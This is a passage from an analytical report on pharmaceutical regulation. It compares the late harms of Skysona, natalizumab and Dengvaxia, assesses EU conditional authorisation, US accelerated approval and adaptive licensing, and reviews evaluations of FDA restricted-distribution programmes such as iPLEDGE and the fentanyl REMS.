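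Very few boys received Skysona commercially. Boston Children's Hospital's *Making history* dates the first treatment outside a trial to 16 March 2023. In November 2024, bluebird bio (2024) reported five "patient starts" so far that year. A start means doctors have collected a boy's cells, so some of the five may not yet have had the infusion. At least six boys had therefore begun commercial treatment by then, and the total was probably not much higher. Skysona's European authorisation lasted only from July to November 2021, according to *The Relevance of Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products in the Field of Transplantation*.

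This number was low because at most about 800 boys in the United States have the disease and only specialised hospitals can give the treatment, not because a regulator had set it. According to BioPharma Dive, bluebird bio had proposed limiting Skysona to boys without a matched sibling donor, but the FDA's 2022 approval had no such limit. In 2025, the FDA restricted Skysona to boys with no available matched donor of any kind.

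Boys who have had the Skysona infusion cannot reverse it, but doctors can look for cancer early. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025) recommends lifelong monitoring, with blood counts at least every three months and regular tests for a dominant family of altered cells. Growth in one family of cells, like movement of a hip implant, can show a problem before the patient becomes ill. It is a less reliable sign than implant movement, because many boys have such growth and nobody knows which insertions will lead to cancer.

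A 15% risk of cancer may well be worth taking for a boy with early symptoms and no suitable donor. David Williams of Boston Children's Hospital, one of the investigators, told Healio that the treatment stops the disease from progressing and that doctors had successfully treated most of the cancers. The tradeoff is harder to judge for boys whose disease would have progressed slowly. Kwilas notes that 45 of the 61 boys in the analysis of benefit had either very slight changes on their brain scans or a pattern that usually causes symptoms only in adulthood. Some of them developed cancer before the treatment had time to help.

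### Comparing the three

| | Natalizumab | Dengvaxia | Skysona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up at first approval | A year or more in about 1,100 MS patients | Two years, plus hospital data for a third | Median of 23.5 months in 67 boys |
| People treated outside trials when the harm became known | About 7,000 | About 830,000 in the Philippines | None |
| Main limits on use at that time | Diagnosis | Age and region | Not yet on sale in the US |
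| Protection for people already treated | Stopping the drug | Early care for dengue | Monitoring for cancer |
| Later restriction | TOUCH | Testing for past infection | Only boys without a matched donor |

The main difference between natalizumab's first launch and the Dengvaxia programme is how much a warning could help people already exposed. Patients take natalizumab every month and the risk rises with time, so in 2005 nearly all of the 7,000 patients could stop before the period of highest risk. The vaccinated children in the Philippines could not undo their vaccination, so limiting the number vaccinated at the start would have mattered much more there.

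For all three medicines, the useful information came from long follow-up and detailed records. Tests on stored blood explained the Dengvaxia signal, and TOUCH's records of each natalizumab patient helped to identify who was most likely to get PML. In both cases the eventual solution was to choose patients better, which a cap on patient numbers could not have done alone.

We cannot tell from these histories how much harm staged exposure would have prevented. The Dengvaxia trials had a control group, so they give a fair estimate of the vaccine's effects, but there was no similar programme that vaccinated 10,000 children and then waited, to compare with the one in the Philippines. Natalizumab returned to the whole US market under TOUCH, with no group of similar patients outside the programme for comparison. Skysona had few commercial patients because the disease is rare and the procedure is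 difficult, so its history does not test a deliberate cap.

The three medicines are also well known because they caused harm. A regulator does not know whether a new medicine will do the same or prove safe, as many do. Suppose that one in 20 medicines with similarly short follow-up has a serious late harm. Limiting all 20 to a small number of patients for three years would protect people from the harmful one, but it would also keep most patients from getting the other 19 during that time. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much each medicine helps and on the true proportion with late harms, which nobody can estimate from a list of medicines chosen for their harms.

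## The record of conditional approval and adaptive licensing

Cohort studies give a fairer picture than well-known cases of harm because they include every medicine that a regulator approved by a particular route over several years and record what happened to each one. Such studies exist for the EU's conditional marketing authorisation and for US accelerated approval, the route by which natalizumab and Skysona reached the American market. There is much less evidence on adaptive licensing, which regulators have hardly tried.

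### How the two routes work

To receive a conditional marketing authorisation, a medicine must meet four criteria, which EMA lists in its 2016 review of the route's first ten years:

1. The medicine's expected benefits exceed its risks.
2. The company will probably be able to supply the missing data.
3. The medicine meets an unmet need, meaning that the EU has no satisfactory authorised treatment or that the new medicine offers a major advantage over existing ones.
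4. The benefit of having the medicine on sale now outweighs the risk from the missing data.

Once the company completes its specific obligations, the yearly renewals end and the authorisation can convert into a standard one. Fierlbeck and Herder (2015) note in *Evidence and Policy in Pharmaceutical Regulation* that regulators can withdraw the medicine or fine the company if it does not meet its obligations.

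In the United States, the FDA grants accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If not, the agency can withdraw it. More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The confirmatory trial is meant to test benefit, so any information it gives about late harm is incidental.

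Congress tightened the American rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. These changes should produce evidence sooner and speed up the response to it, but they do not limit how many patients take the drug in the meantime.

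The EU reform also sets no cap on patient numbers for conditional authorisation, and it reflects more concern about patients getting too little access than too much. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, as EPTRI reports, but the current rules still apply. An introductory passage in the February 2026 compromise text, Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), says that conditionally authorised medicines "do not always reach the patient". A legal commentary, Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, predicts that the reform will give the European Commission more scope to grant conditional authorisations. It also says that standard authorisations, which now run for five years, will have no expiry date unless the Commission sets a five-year limit because of safety concerns. For most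 medicines, this removes a scheduled review at five years, when some late harms would have had time to appear, although companies must still report safety problems as they arise.

### What became of the medicines

Between July 2006 and June 2016, the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations, 17 for cancer and nine for infectious diseases. According to EMA, 11 had converted to standard authorisations by the end of that period, and it took about four years on average to obtain comprehensive data. Companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. The remaining 17 authorisations were still conditional, none of them for longer than five years. Regulators had not revoked or suspended any of the 30.

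One explanation for this clean record is careful selection. EMA's committee considered the conditional route for another 22 applications that failed, and judged each time that the risks outweighed the benefits. But 30 medicines are too few to rule out an occasional harmful one. If one in 20 had a harm serious enough to force it off the market, a group of 30 would still have a 21% chance of including none. By the rule of three, the true proportion could be as high as about 10%, even if regulators had watched all 30 long enough for late harms to appear.

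*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those years. One, belantamab mafodotin for multiple myeloma, lost its authorisation 3.3 years after approval, following a recommendation against its yearly renewal. Another company withdrew its medicine voluntarily. The estimated median time to conversion or withdrawal was 4.5 years.

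The table compares these two groups with the 52 American cancer drugs in the study of safety actions mentioned above.

| Group | Followed until | Converted | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 EU medicines, 2006–2016 | June 2016 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| 26 EU cancer medicines, 2017–2022 | March 2025 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 52 US cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | April 2025 | 33 | 11 | 8 |

The American drugs had all been on sale for at least four years when the count ended, while some of the European ones had only just gone on sale. The table therefore doesn't show that the FDA resolves cases faster.

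Confirmatory trials often finish late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, published in 2026, reports that 18 of the 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed the deadline for their trials. By August 2025, accelerated approvals for 31 cancer uses had been withdrawn. The FDA had granted 23 of these on the basis of trials without a comparison group, and they were withdrawn five years after approval on average, with one withdrawn after more than ten.

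How punctual companies appear depends on how researchers count delays. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (2020) compared the studies that EMA and the FDA had required for the same group of cancer drugs. By December 2018, companies had met all their obligations on time for only one of 12 uses in Europe and five of 17 in the United States. This study counted a use as late if even one obligation was late. EMA counted each obligation separately and found that companies generally kept to the due dates and delivered 20 of 61 sets of data more than a month early.

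Companies can also deliver on time after regulators have agreed to a weaker study. EMA's review counts only three major changes among 87 obligations, and 11 extensions of more than a year. Two of the major changes replaced a planned study with an observational one, in which researchers analyse treatment that patients are receiving anyway. For the epilepsy drug Diacomit, the original plan was a randomised trial against placebo, but the research group running it broke up and new data suggested the trial would not answer the question. For the HIV drug Intelence, too few patients joined the original study. Without a randomised comparison group, it is harder to tell a late harm from the ordinary course of the disease.

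### Makena

The FDA can be slow to withdraw a drug even after the confirmatory trial has failed. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The FDA took this as a sign that babies would be healthier.

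The confirmatory trial of Makena enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies' health was no better with the drug. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the approval did not end until April 2023. By then Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including more than three after the trial failed.

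The dispute over Makena was about whether the drug worked. Regulators and companies can move faster when a drug causes a striking harm. Natalizumab's manufacturer suspended sales within weeks of the first cases of brain disease. A late harm that looks like an ordinary illness would probably lead to a longer dispute, because the company could reasonably argue that the extra cases were due to chance.

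### How often new safety problems appear

Downing and colleagues (2017) studied new medicines that the FDA approved by any route between 2001 and 2010. About a third later drew a serious safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, reports these figures and also cites an older study in which half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. Most would have come after the four years or so that an EU medicine typically spends on a conditional authorisation.

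*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, a much higher proportion than in Downing's study, but it counts ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings, which 33 of the drugs received. There were only six new boxed warnings, four drugs with public safety communications and two withdrawals for safety reasons. Even if these all involved different drugs, they would make up 23% of the group, compared with a third in Downing's study. However, the cancer drugs had been on sale for a shorter time, and neither figure shows what would have happened to the same drugs under traditional approval.

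The study also suggests that regulators find more problems when they ask companies to look for them. The FDA required the confirmatory study to include a safety analysis for 13 of the 52 drugs, and 12 of those 13 later drew a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Another explanation is that the FDA asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem.

A safety action did not always stop a drug's use from widening. Nine of the 36 drugs later received accelerated approval for additional uses. Each approval may have been reasonable, because doctors can manage many known side effects and cancer patients may accept serious ones. But under staged exposure, the regulator would have decided in advance which results would delay the next step.

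### Long follow-up without a cap

The European record partly supports the common objection that the studies missing at conditional approval test whether a medicine works and reveal little about whether it is safe. Of the 77 clinical studies that regulators imposed as specific obligations in the first ten years, EMA classifies 51 as studies of both efficacy and safety, nine as safety studies and six as efficacy studies. But only 13 had safety as the primary endpoint, the outcome that researchers normally use to decide how many patients they need, and a study large enough to measure tumour response can easily be too small to reveal a rare harm.

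Some of the required studies were nevertheless much larger than the earlier ones. The main study of the skin cancer drug Erivedge before approval had 104 patients, and the study the company had to complete afterwards had 800. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 200, the larger study raises the chance of seeing at least one case from 41% to 98%, if researchers follow all the patients for long enough.

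The imposed studies also tend to be longer than the main studies before approval. Treatment and follow-up were clearly longer in 50 of the 77, and more than five times as long in seven. At the time of approval, 48 of the studies were already running, so their participants formed a leading cohort that had started treatment before ordinary patients could. Conditional approval therefore provides one part of staged exposure, but the regulator does not make other patients wait while this cohort is observed.

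For recent cancer medicines, the safety data usually arrive last. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list the type and due date of each medicine's final obligation. (They report 35 obligations in total, though the entries in their list add up to 49.) The final obligation concerned safety for 14 of the 26 medicines and efficacy for the other 12. The median due date was 5.2 years after approval for the safety obligations and 1.7 years for the efficacy ones. By March 2025, 11 of the 14 medicines with a final safety obligation still had only conditional approval, compared with three of the other 12.

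Patients can receive the medicines before those results are available. In Spain, which the researchers used as an example, the public health system agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 medicines, at a median of 2.4 years after authorisation. A public health system can limit exposure after approval by delaying or refusing payment, but Spain usually agreed to pay well before the safety studies were due.

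Some obligations do suit the detection of late harms. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (2026) examined 11 gene therapies with conditional authorisation in the EU. For three haemophilia treatments, the obligations consisted mainly of following patients for longer, which could reveal a late cancer of the kind seen with Skysona.

### Do small patient groups make a cap unnecessary?

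Defenders of conditional approval can reply that a formal cap on exposure is unnecessary because the diseases are rare, and a company cannot expose a million people to a drug if only a few thousand have the disease. In the first ten years, 14 of the 30 medicines were for rare diseases, as were 15 of the 26 newer cancer medicines.

This works well for a disease like the one Skysona treats, but "rare" diseases vary widely in how many people they affect. The EU counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 5 people in 10,000. In a population of about 450 million, that allows up to 225,000 patients, or 75 times the cap of 3,000 in the earlier calculations. If all of them took a medicine that harms 1 in 1,000, it would harm 225 people. The first Covid-19 vaccines, which most European adults received, also entered the market with conditional authorisations.

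The group of patients given a drug can also grow. Companies often test a new cancer drug first in people for whom other treatments have failed, and later in people at an earlier stage. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that European treatment guidelines now strongly recommend two of the 26 medicines, lorlatinib and selpercatinib, as a first treatment, although their first conditional authorisations included patients already treated with other drugs.

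Widening a drug's use in this way is risky when a harm appears late, because the first patients may not live long enough to reveal it. The safety data for the 26 medicines covered a median of about 411 patients. If all 411 survived for three years, there would be a 98% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100 after that time. If half of the remaining patients died of their cancer each year, about 51 would be left after three years, and the chance would fall to 40%. Patients at an earlier stage live longer, so more of them would survive to experience the harm, and a good safety record in the first group is weak evidence about the second.

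A small patient group limits how many people a late harm can affect, but nobody chose its size for that purpose. The number of patients depends on how common the disease is and on the company's plans for new uses of the drug, and it can rise before the long-term results arrive.

### How adaptive licensing would widen access

Under adaptive licensing, the group of patients eligible for a drug was meant to grow with the evidence. In a later article, Eichler and colleagues repeat the proposal's 2012 definition of it as "a prospectively planned, flexible approach". A company would start with smaller trials and seek a licence for a limited population, usually people with a serious disease and few alternatives. It would then run further studies in other groups of patients. Regulators would review the licence at several planned points and widen or narrow it, and health insurers and public payers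 would adjust their coverage at the same time.

Suppose that a disease is severe in 2,000 people, moderate in 20,000 and mild in 200,000. A new drug harms 1 in 1,000 users, and the harm takes three years to appear. If everyone takes the drug at once, the expected number of cases is 222. Under adaptive licensing, the 2,000 severe patients would take it first. On average two of them would be harmed, with an 86% chance of at least one case. If there were none, the regulator would extend the licence to the moderate group, where the harm would almost certainly appear. If the regulator stops extending the licence once a case appears, the expected total is fewer than five.

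That result requires the regulator to wait three years at each step, so people with the mild form would wait at least six years for a drug that is safe for 999 in 1,000 of them. Eichler and colleagues call the period during which treatment can still help a patient the treatment window of opportunity. If the number of new patients each year is steady, a year's delay means that one year's worth of patients miss this window, whether the disease takes months or decades to run its course. They use this to argue for early access, but it applies equally to patients whom the first licence leaves out. The more weight regulators give this argument, the harder it becomes to delay the next step until late results arrive.

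Conditional approval and adaptive licensing differ mainly in what regulators plan in advance. Under conditional approval, they decide which studies the company must still complete, and at each renewal they consider whether the medicine should stay on the market. Under adaptive licensing, they would also plan who could receive the medicine next and what evidence would justify that. People never fully agreed on how much new law adaptive licensing would need. The 2012 article *Adaptive licensing* notes that some saw it as an extension of existing rules, while others expected a transformation that might require legislation.

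Proponents of adaptive licensing deny that they would accept more dangerous drugs. Eichler and colleagues stress that expected benefits must still exceed expected risks for the patients covered by the first licence, and that only the uncertainty around those estimates would be greater. They predict that fewer patients would be harmed over a drug's lifetime, even though regulators would have less data at the start. This is plausible if the first group stays small and the follow-up is long. However, nobody can include an unimagined harm in a calculation of expected risk, so the benefit–risk test cannot replace a limit on how many patients receive the drug at first.

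### The European pilot and its critics

EMA tested the idea in a pilot called adaptive pathways, which began in March 2014. EMA's announcement of the results, *Adaptive pathways* (2016), reports that companies submitted 62 applications. EMA chose 18 for in-depth meetings with other interested groups. Six went on to formal advice from EMA together with health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, which advise health systems on whether a medicine is worth paying for, and one received scientific advice from EMA alone. EMA judged most of the proposals unsuitable and told those companies to use the traditional route.

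The pilot tested whether companies and public bodies could agree on a plan. It did not test staged exposure, because the medicines were still in phase 1 or phase 2 trials when the discussions took place. No patients were taking them under a licence, so there were no results on whether a narrow first licence would reveal a late harm.

Critics objected to how little EMA disclosed. In a joint statement, three groups, including the Nordic Cochrane Centre, which reviews medical evidence, complained that the final report did not identify the diseases, planned trials or patient representatives involved. The statement appears in *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), on the website of Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin. EMA answered that discussions at such an early stage involve commercially sensitive information. That is a normal reason for withholding details about one product,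 but withholding them here prevented outsiders from judging a proposal that could change how regulators approve medicines in general.

A more serious criticism concerned real-world data, which come from routine care through sources such as registers and medical records. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments, concluded that neither industry nor EMA knew how to get reliable results from such data after approval. Its statement, reprinted in Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016), relies on EMA's own assessment of the applications. EMA had found most companies' plans for collecting real-world data vague, with too little detail on how they would learn more about safety. It also found no proper discussion of bias. These findings were damaging because the scheme would accept less evidence at the start on the expectation that more would follow.

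Supporters had two answers. *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways* (2018) points out that conditional authorisation, the legal tool that adaptive pathways would use, usually obliges companies to run confirmatory trials and not just observational studies. Eichler and colleagues wanted to combine randomised trials with other methods, and to decide in advance where those other methods would be convincing. How well the second answer works for late harm depends on the illness. A patient register could reveal a disease as rare as the brain infection that natalizumab causes. It would be much less useful for a harm like Dengvaxia's, which doctors could identify only by comparing vaccinated children with a control group.

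Off-label prescribing could also undermine the initial narrow licence. In the example above, if one in ten of the 220,000 patients outside the severe group obtained the drug anyway, they would add about 22 expected cases, several times the total expected if only patients within the licence took it. Eichler and colleagues propose that regulators, payers and companies work together to discourage such use. Payers can probably do the most, because they can refuse to pay for patients outside the licence. But EMA's report, as quoted by Prescrire, found that most companies in the pilot had submitted little about their reimbursement plans.

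A plan for widening a licence must also allow regulators to narrow it, and experience with withdrawals gives reason to doubt that they would. Fierlbeck and Herder call companies' compliance with required post-approval studies "woeful" and regulators' ability to enforce those requirements variable at best. They also worry that agreeing to a plan with a company may make it harder for a regulator to judge the later results independently. EMA's 2016 announcement partly addresses these concerns, since the agreed plan for further studies becomes a legal duty once the medicine is authorised. However, a duty to supply data does not ensure that anyone will act on them, and conditional authorisation already included such a duty.

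The three groups behind the joint statement called the pilot a failure and wanted EMA to retract it, while IQWiG wanted a pause to rethink the concept. EMA instead remained open to new proposals, planned a workshop for December 2016 and moved the work into the advice it gives jointly with HTA bodies. Adaptive pathways had never been a separate type of authorisation, and the pilot did not create one. The idea of joint advice has lasted better than the pilot, and the Council of the EU's 2026 compromise text provides for EMA to give scientific advice in parallel with HTA bodies, so that a company can hear early what both will want to know. Companies may still begin with a narrow group of patients and apply for wider use later, but they largely choose the pace.

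## What evaluations of restricted distribution programmes found

Adaptive licensing would rely on doctors to keep to a narrow licence, but American doctors are allowed to prescribe outside it. Restricted distribution enforces its limits by preventing pharmacies and clinics from dispensing the drug until certain checks are complete. Evaluations of these programmes show how well such checks work against harms that regulators already know about.

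### How the programmes work

The United States had strict programmes before it had a general law for them. When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998, decades after the drug had caused limb defects in babies, the manufacturer had to register prescribers, pharmacies and patients and require pregnancy tests. Makers of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, already made its supply conditional on blood tests.

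Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, was harder to control because far more people take it. It has been on sale since 1982, and one study found that it raised the risk of malformations about 25-fold. After earlier programmes had limited success, the FDA asked manufacturers for a stricter one. The result was iPLEDGE, which began in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes the main steps:

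1. Every wholesaler, pharmacy, prescriber and patient, male or female, registers in a single database.
2. Before a woman starts the drug, her doctor enters two negative pregnancy tests and the two forms of contraception she has agreed to use.
3. Each month the doctor enters another negative test, and the patient separately enters her contraceptives, which must match the doctor's entry.
4. The pharmacy obtains authorisation from the programme and dispenses at most 30 days' supply.

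The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave such programmes a common legal framework, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). Some REMS only provide information, such as a leaflet for patients. The FDA can add restrictions on prescribing or supply only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. The drug company runs the programme and normally reports on it after 18 months, three years and seven years. In June 2025, 64 of the 70 active REMS had restrictions, according to the conference slides *Mitigating Exposures to Teratogenic Medications* (Maro, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

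### What the companies' reports could show

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined the first four years of these programmes. The auditors read companies' reports on 49 REMS and the FDA's reviews of them. The FDA had concluded that seven of the 49 met all their goals and 21 did not. For the other 21, it either could not tell or had not reached a conclusion. Only one of the 19 programmes with restrictions met all its goals.

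The other programmes may still have prevented harm. When the FDA judged that a programme was falling short, it was usually because patients or prescribers knew too little about the risk. Companies measured this knowledge with surveys, which can show whether a patient remembers a warning but not whether the warning prevented an injury. The FDA also criticised the surveys for their small and unrepresentative samples.

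Almost half of the reports also lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the agency had no power to penalise companies for this. It had formally evaluated only one of the 32 restricted programmes approved by the end of 2011, although the law required at least one evaluation every year. That evaluation concerned isotretinoin, but nobody had data on the drug's use before the restrictions began.

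Baseline data are often missing because many REMS start on the day a drug goes on sale. Researchers must then compare the drug with a similar one that has no restrictions, and the patients who take the two drugs may differ. The FDA accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, and in 2024 it published draft guidance on linking a programme's design to the outcomes it should measure.

### Programmes to prevent exposure in pregnancy

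Pregnancies are easier to count than most drug harms, so they provide the best evidence on whether restrictions change outcomes. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2006) studied a programme that the health system Kaiser Permanente ran before iPLEDGE, which required a pregnancy test for each supply of the drug. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, used the records of 8,344 women to compare iPLEDGE with the national programme it replaced. The table also includes studies of mycophenolate, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs, and Qsymia, a weight-loss drug, taken from slides by Maro and colleagues.

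| Drug and comparison | Measure | Comparison group | With the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin, before and after Kaiser's programme | Fetal exposures | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| Isotretinoin, previous national programme and iPLEDGE | Fetal exposures per 1,000 courses | 3.11 | 2.67 |
| Two antibiotic pills for acne, and isotretinoin under iPLEDGE | Pregnancies per 1,000 person-years | 25.2 | 5.0 |
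| Mycophenolate, before and after its REMS | Already pregnant at the start, per 1,000 treatment episodes | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Mycophenolate, before and after its REMS | Conceptions per 1,000 years of treatment | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Topiramate, which has no REMS, and Qsymia, which contains it | Already pregnant at the start, per 1,000 treatment episodes | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Shin and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of fetal exposure between iPLEDGE and its predecessor, but there were only 29 exposures in total. With so few, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a halving of the rate. The study also compared two strict programmes, so it could not measure how many more exposures either prevented than a warning on the label would have.

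The comparison with antibiotics overstates the programme's effect. Pregnancy was five times as common among women taking antibiotics as among those taking isotretinoin, but women who want a baby would avoid isotretinoin whether or not iPLEDGE existed. Teenagers rarely plan a pregnancy, and among them the rate was still roughly 60% lower with isotretinoin. This suggests that some of the difference comes from the programme or from general knowledge of the danger, though the study could not separate the two.

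Canada's programme for isotretinoin is voluntary and includes written consent, pregnancy tests and advice to use two contraceptives. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, an article on media coverage of drug research, summarises a study of 59,271 Canadian women who took 102,308 courses of the drug. Depending on the definition, 186–367 pregnancies occurred during treatment, or 1.8–3.6 per 1,000 courses. The iPLEDGE rate of 2.67 is within that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies identified pregnancies differently, but it does not suggest that the compulsory system does much better.

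The mycophenolate figures suggest that checks are most useful before treatment starts. After the drug's REMS was introduced, initially as prescriber training and a signed form, far fewer women were already pregnant when they started the drug, but the rate of conception during treatment hardly changed. Similarly, the Kaiser study found that pregnancies among isotretinoin users occurred mainly because patients did not use two contraceptives. A pregnancy test can keep a pregnant woman from starting a drug but does not prevent later conception. The pattern isn't universal, since Qsymia users also had fewer conceptions during treatment than topiramate users.

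Counts of reported cases are less informative. Researchers found that the FDA received 6,740 reports of pregnancy among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017, with a peak of 768 in 2006 and 218–310 a year after 2011. NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy* cites an editorial warning that such figures cannot show whether iPLEDGE works. The number of reports depends on how many women take the drug and how carefully anyone looks for pregnancies, and iPLEDGE may have changed both. The programme collected better data, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the FDA had not published them or said whether it thought iPLEDGE had succeeded.

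### Fentanyl for patients who should not have had it

Fast-acting fentanyl products, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose, are approved only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids regularly. A dose can kill someone whose body is not used to opioids. From March 2012, prescribers, pharmacies, distributors and patients all had to enrol in a REMS. Prescribers and pharmacists completed training, and patients signed a form confirming they understood the risks.

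Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, examined nearly 100,000 prescriptions that Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, covered between 2010 and 2014. They compared prescribing after the programme began with a projection of the earlier trend. Prescribing fell by about 27% when the programme began, but it started to rise again about a year later and returned to its earlier level. By then fewer doctors were prescribing the products, so each was writing more prescriptions on average.

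The programme seems to have had a more lasting effect on the dangerous practice of prescribing the drug to patients with no record of regular opioid use. Before the programme began, these patients received 30% of first prescriptions. That share fell by more than a fifth at the start and continued to decline. However, 72% of all prescriptions over the five years went to patients with no cancer diagnosis in the same year, and the main analysis found no significant change in that share. The study used insurance records to identify who received the drug and did not measure overdoses or deaths.

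The manufacturers' own assessments also showed misuse. *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these assessments, which combined surveys with insurance claims. Five years into the programme, between 35% and 55% of patients were receiving the products inappropriately, according to a summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site. The FDA concluded in its own five-year evaluation that the programme "is not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives" (Medical Xpress, 2019). Caleb Alexander, one of the researchers, said the FDA and the manufacturers had relied too much on surveys and had missed chances to make substantial changes.

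Every patient in the fentanyl programme had enrolled, so the companies had the list of patients that staged exposure would need. But the eligibility check was weak, and the authorities did not respond firmly when the data showed that many patients were outside the approved group. A regulator that relied on a similar programme to keep a first group of patients small would risk the same failures.

### Why the clozapine and CAR-T programmes ended

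The FDA stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part in the clozapine REMS in February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. The programme had required pharmacies to check each patient's enrolment and white blood cell count before supplying the drug. The FDA (2025) says the risk of severe neutropenia is greatest in the first 18 weeks of treatment but never falls to zero, and it still recommends regular blood tests.

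The FDA ended the compulsory clozapine programme, or REMS, mainly because it judged that doctors no longer need it to manage the risk. Studies covering 20 years of data suggested that prescribers understand the danger and the need for blood tests much better than they did when the agency approved the drug in 1989. In November 2024, advisory committee members generally agreed that testing should continue but that doctors no longer needed to document the results through the REMS.

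The other reason was access to treatment. Clozapine is for people whose schizophrenia has not improved on other drugs, and for some people at risk of suicide, so an interruption can be dangerous. Patients and caregivers told the committee that the programme sometimes blocked their treatment, and Psychiatric News (2025) reports that some interruptions were life-threatening. This is good evidence that the harm occurred, but the FDA's communication gives no estimate of how many patients lost treatment, so those losses cannot be compared with the infections the programme prevented.

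CAR-T therapies treat certain blood cancers with the patient's own immune cells, which technicians modify to attack the cancer. Within days or weeks, the therapies can cause a dangerous release of cytokines, like the one in the TGN1412 trial, or damage the nervous system. Under the REMS, hospitals needed special certification to give these therapies and an immediate supply of tocilizumab, a drug that treats the cytokine reaction. In June 2025, the FDA removed the REMS for all six approved CAR-T therapies (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

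The FDA (2025) notice on CAR-T cites established treatment guidelines, doctors' long experience with the reactions, and stable rates of reported cases. The agency also cut the time patients must stay near a treatment centre from four weeks to two, and expects the changes to help people in rural areas. CLL Society's *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025) predicts little immediate effect, because the treatment is still expensive and complex and few hospitals offer it. As with Skysona, these barriers limit the number of people exposed more than any rule does.

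The FDA still requires CAR-T manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years to look for second cancers. This follow-up was separate from the REMS, which dealt with early reactions. Doctors can learn to manage an early reaction within a few years, but that experience gives them little information about a cancer that might appear in year 12.

### What the restrictions cost

A study in Maro and colleagues' review estimated that isotretinoin use fell by 23% among men and 46% among women after iPLEDGE began. If women's use had fallen only as much as men's, it would have been over 40% higher. Some of the women who did not take the drug may have been planning a pregnancy, as the programme intended. Others may have gone without an effective treatment because they could not manage the monthly visits and deadlines. It is not possible to tell from these figures how many women were in each group, and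 men's use may also have fallen partly because of the paperwork.

Restrictions take up professionals' time too. A former hospital pharmacist, testifying for NCHR, a US health research group, said that some orders for REMS drugs took an hour or more. The pharmacist might have had over 300 orders to check in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than two minutes for each. Control over supply can also affect competition. Makers of generic drugs have complained that brand-name companies used REMS to delay generic products, according to AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl*.

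A burdensome programme may therefore reduce the number of people exposed even without a numerical cap. But this is a poor substitute for a cap, because nobody chooses the size of the reduction and the patients who drop out are likely to be those who find appointments and paperwork hardest, not those who would benefit least from the drug.

### What a register can do about an unknown harm

A complete register would help researchers detect an unknown harm because it identifies everyone who took the drug. Suppose that 20,000 people take a drug and 20 of them, or 1 in 1,000, develop a cancer years later. If only 1% of such events reach the FDA's database of voluntary reports, the chance that the database will contain even one of the 20 cases is less than one in five. With a register, researchers could match patients' names against cancer records, find most of the cases and compare the rate with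 that of similar people who never took the drug.

Restricted distribution also makes it possible to stop supply quickly. If iPLEDGE stopped authorising prescriptions today, the last patients would run out of isotretinoin within about a month. Stopping supply cannot help people who have already had a single infusion of CAR-T cells, but doctors could still use a register to call them in for tests.

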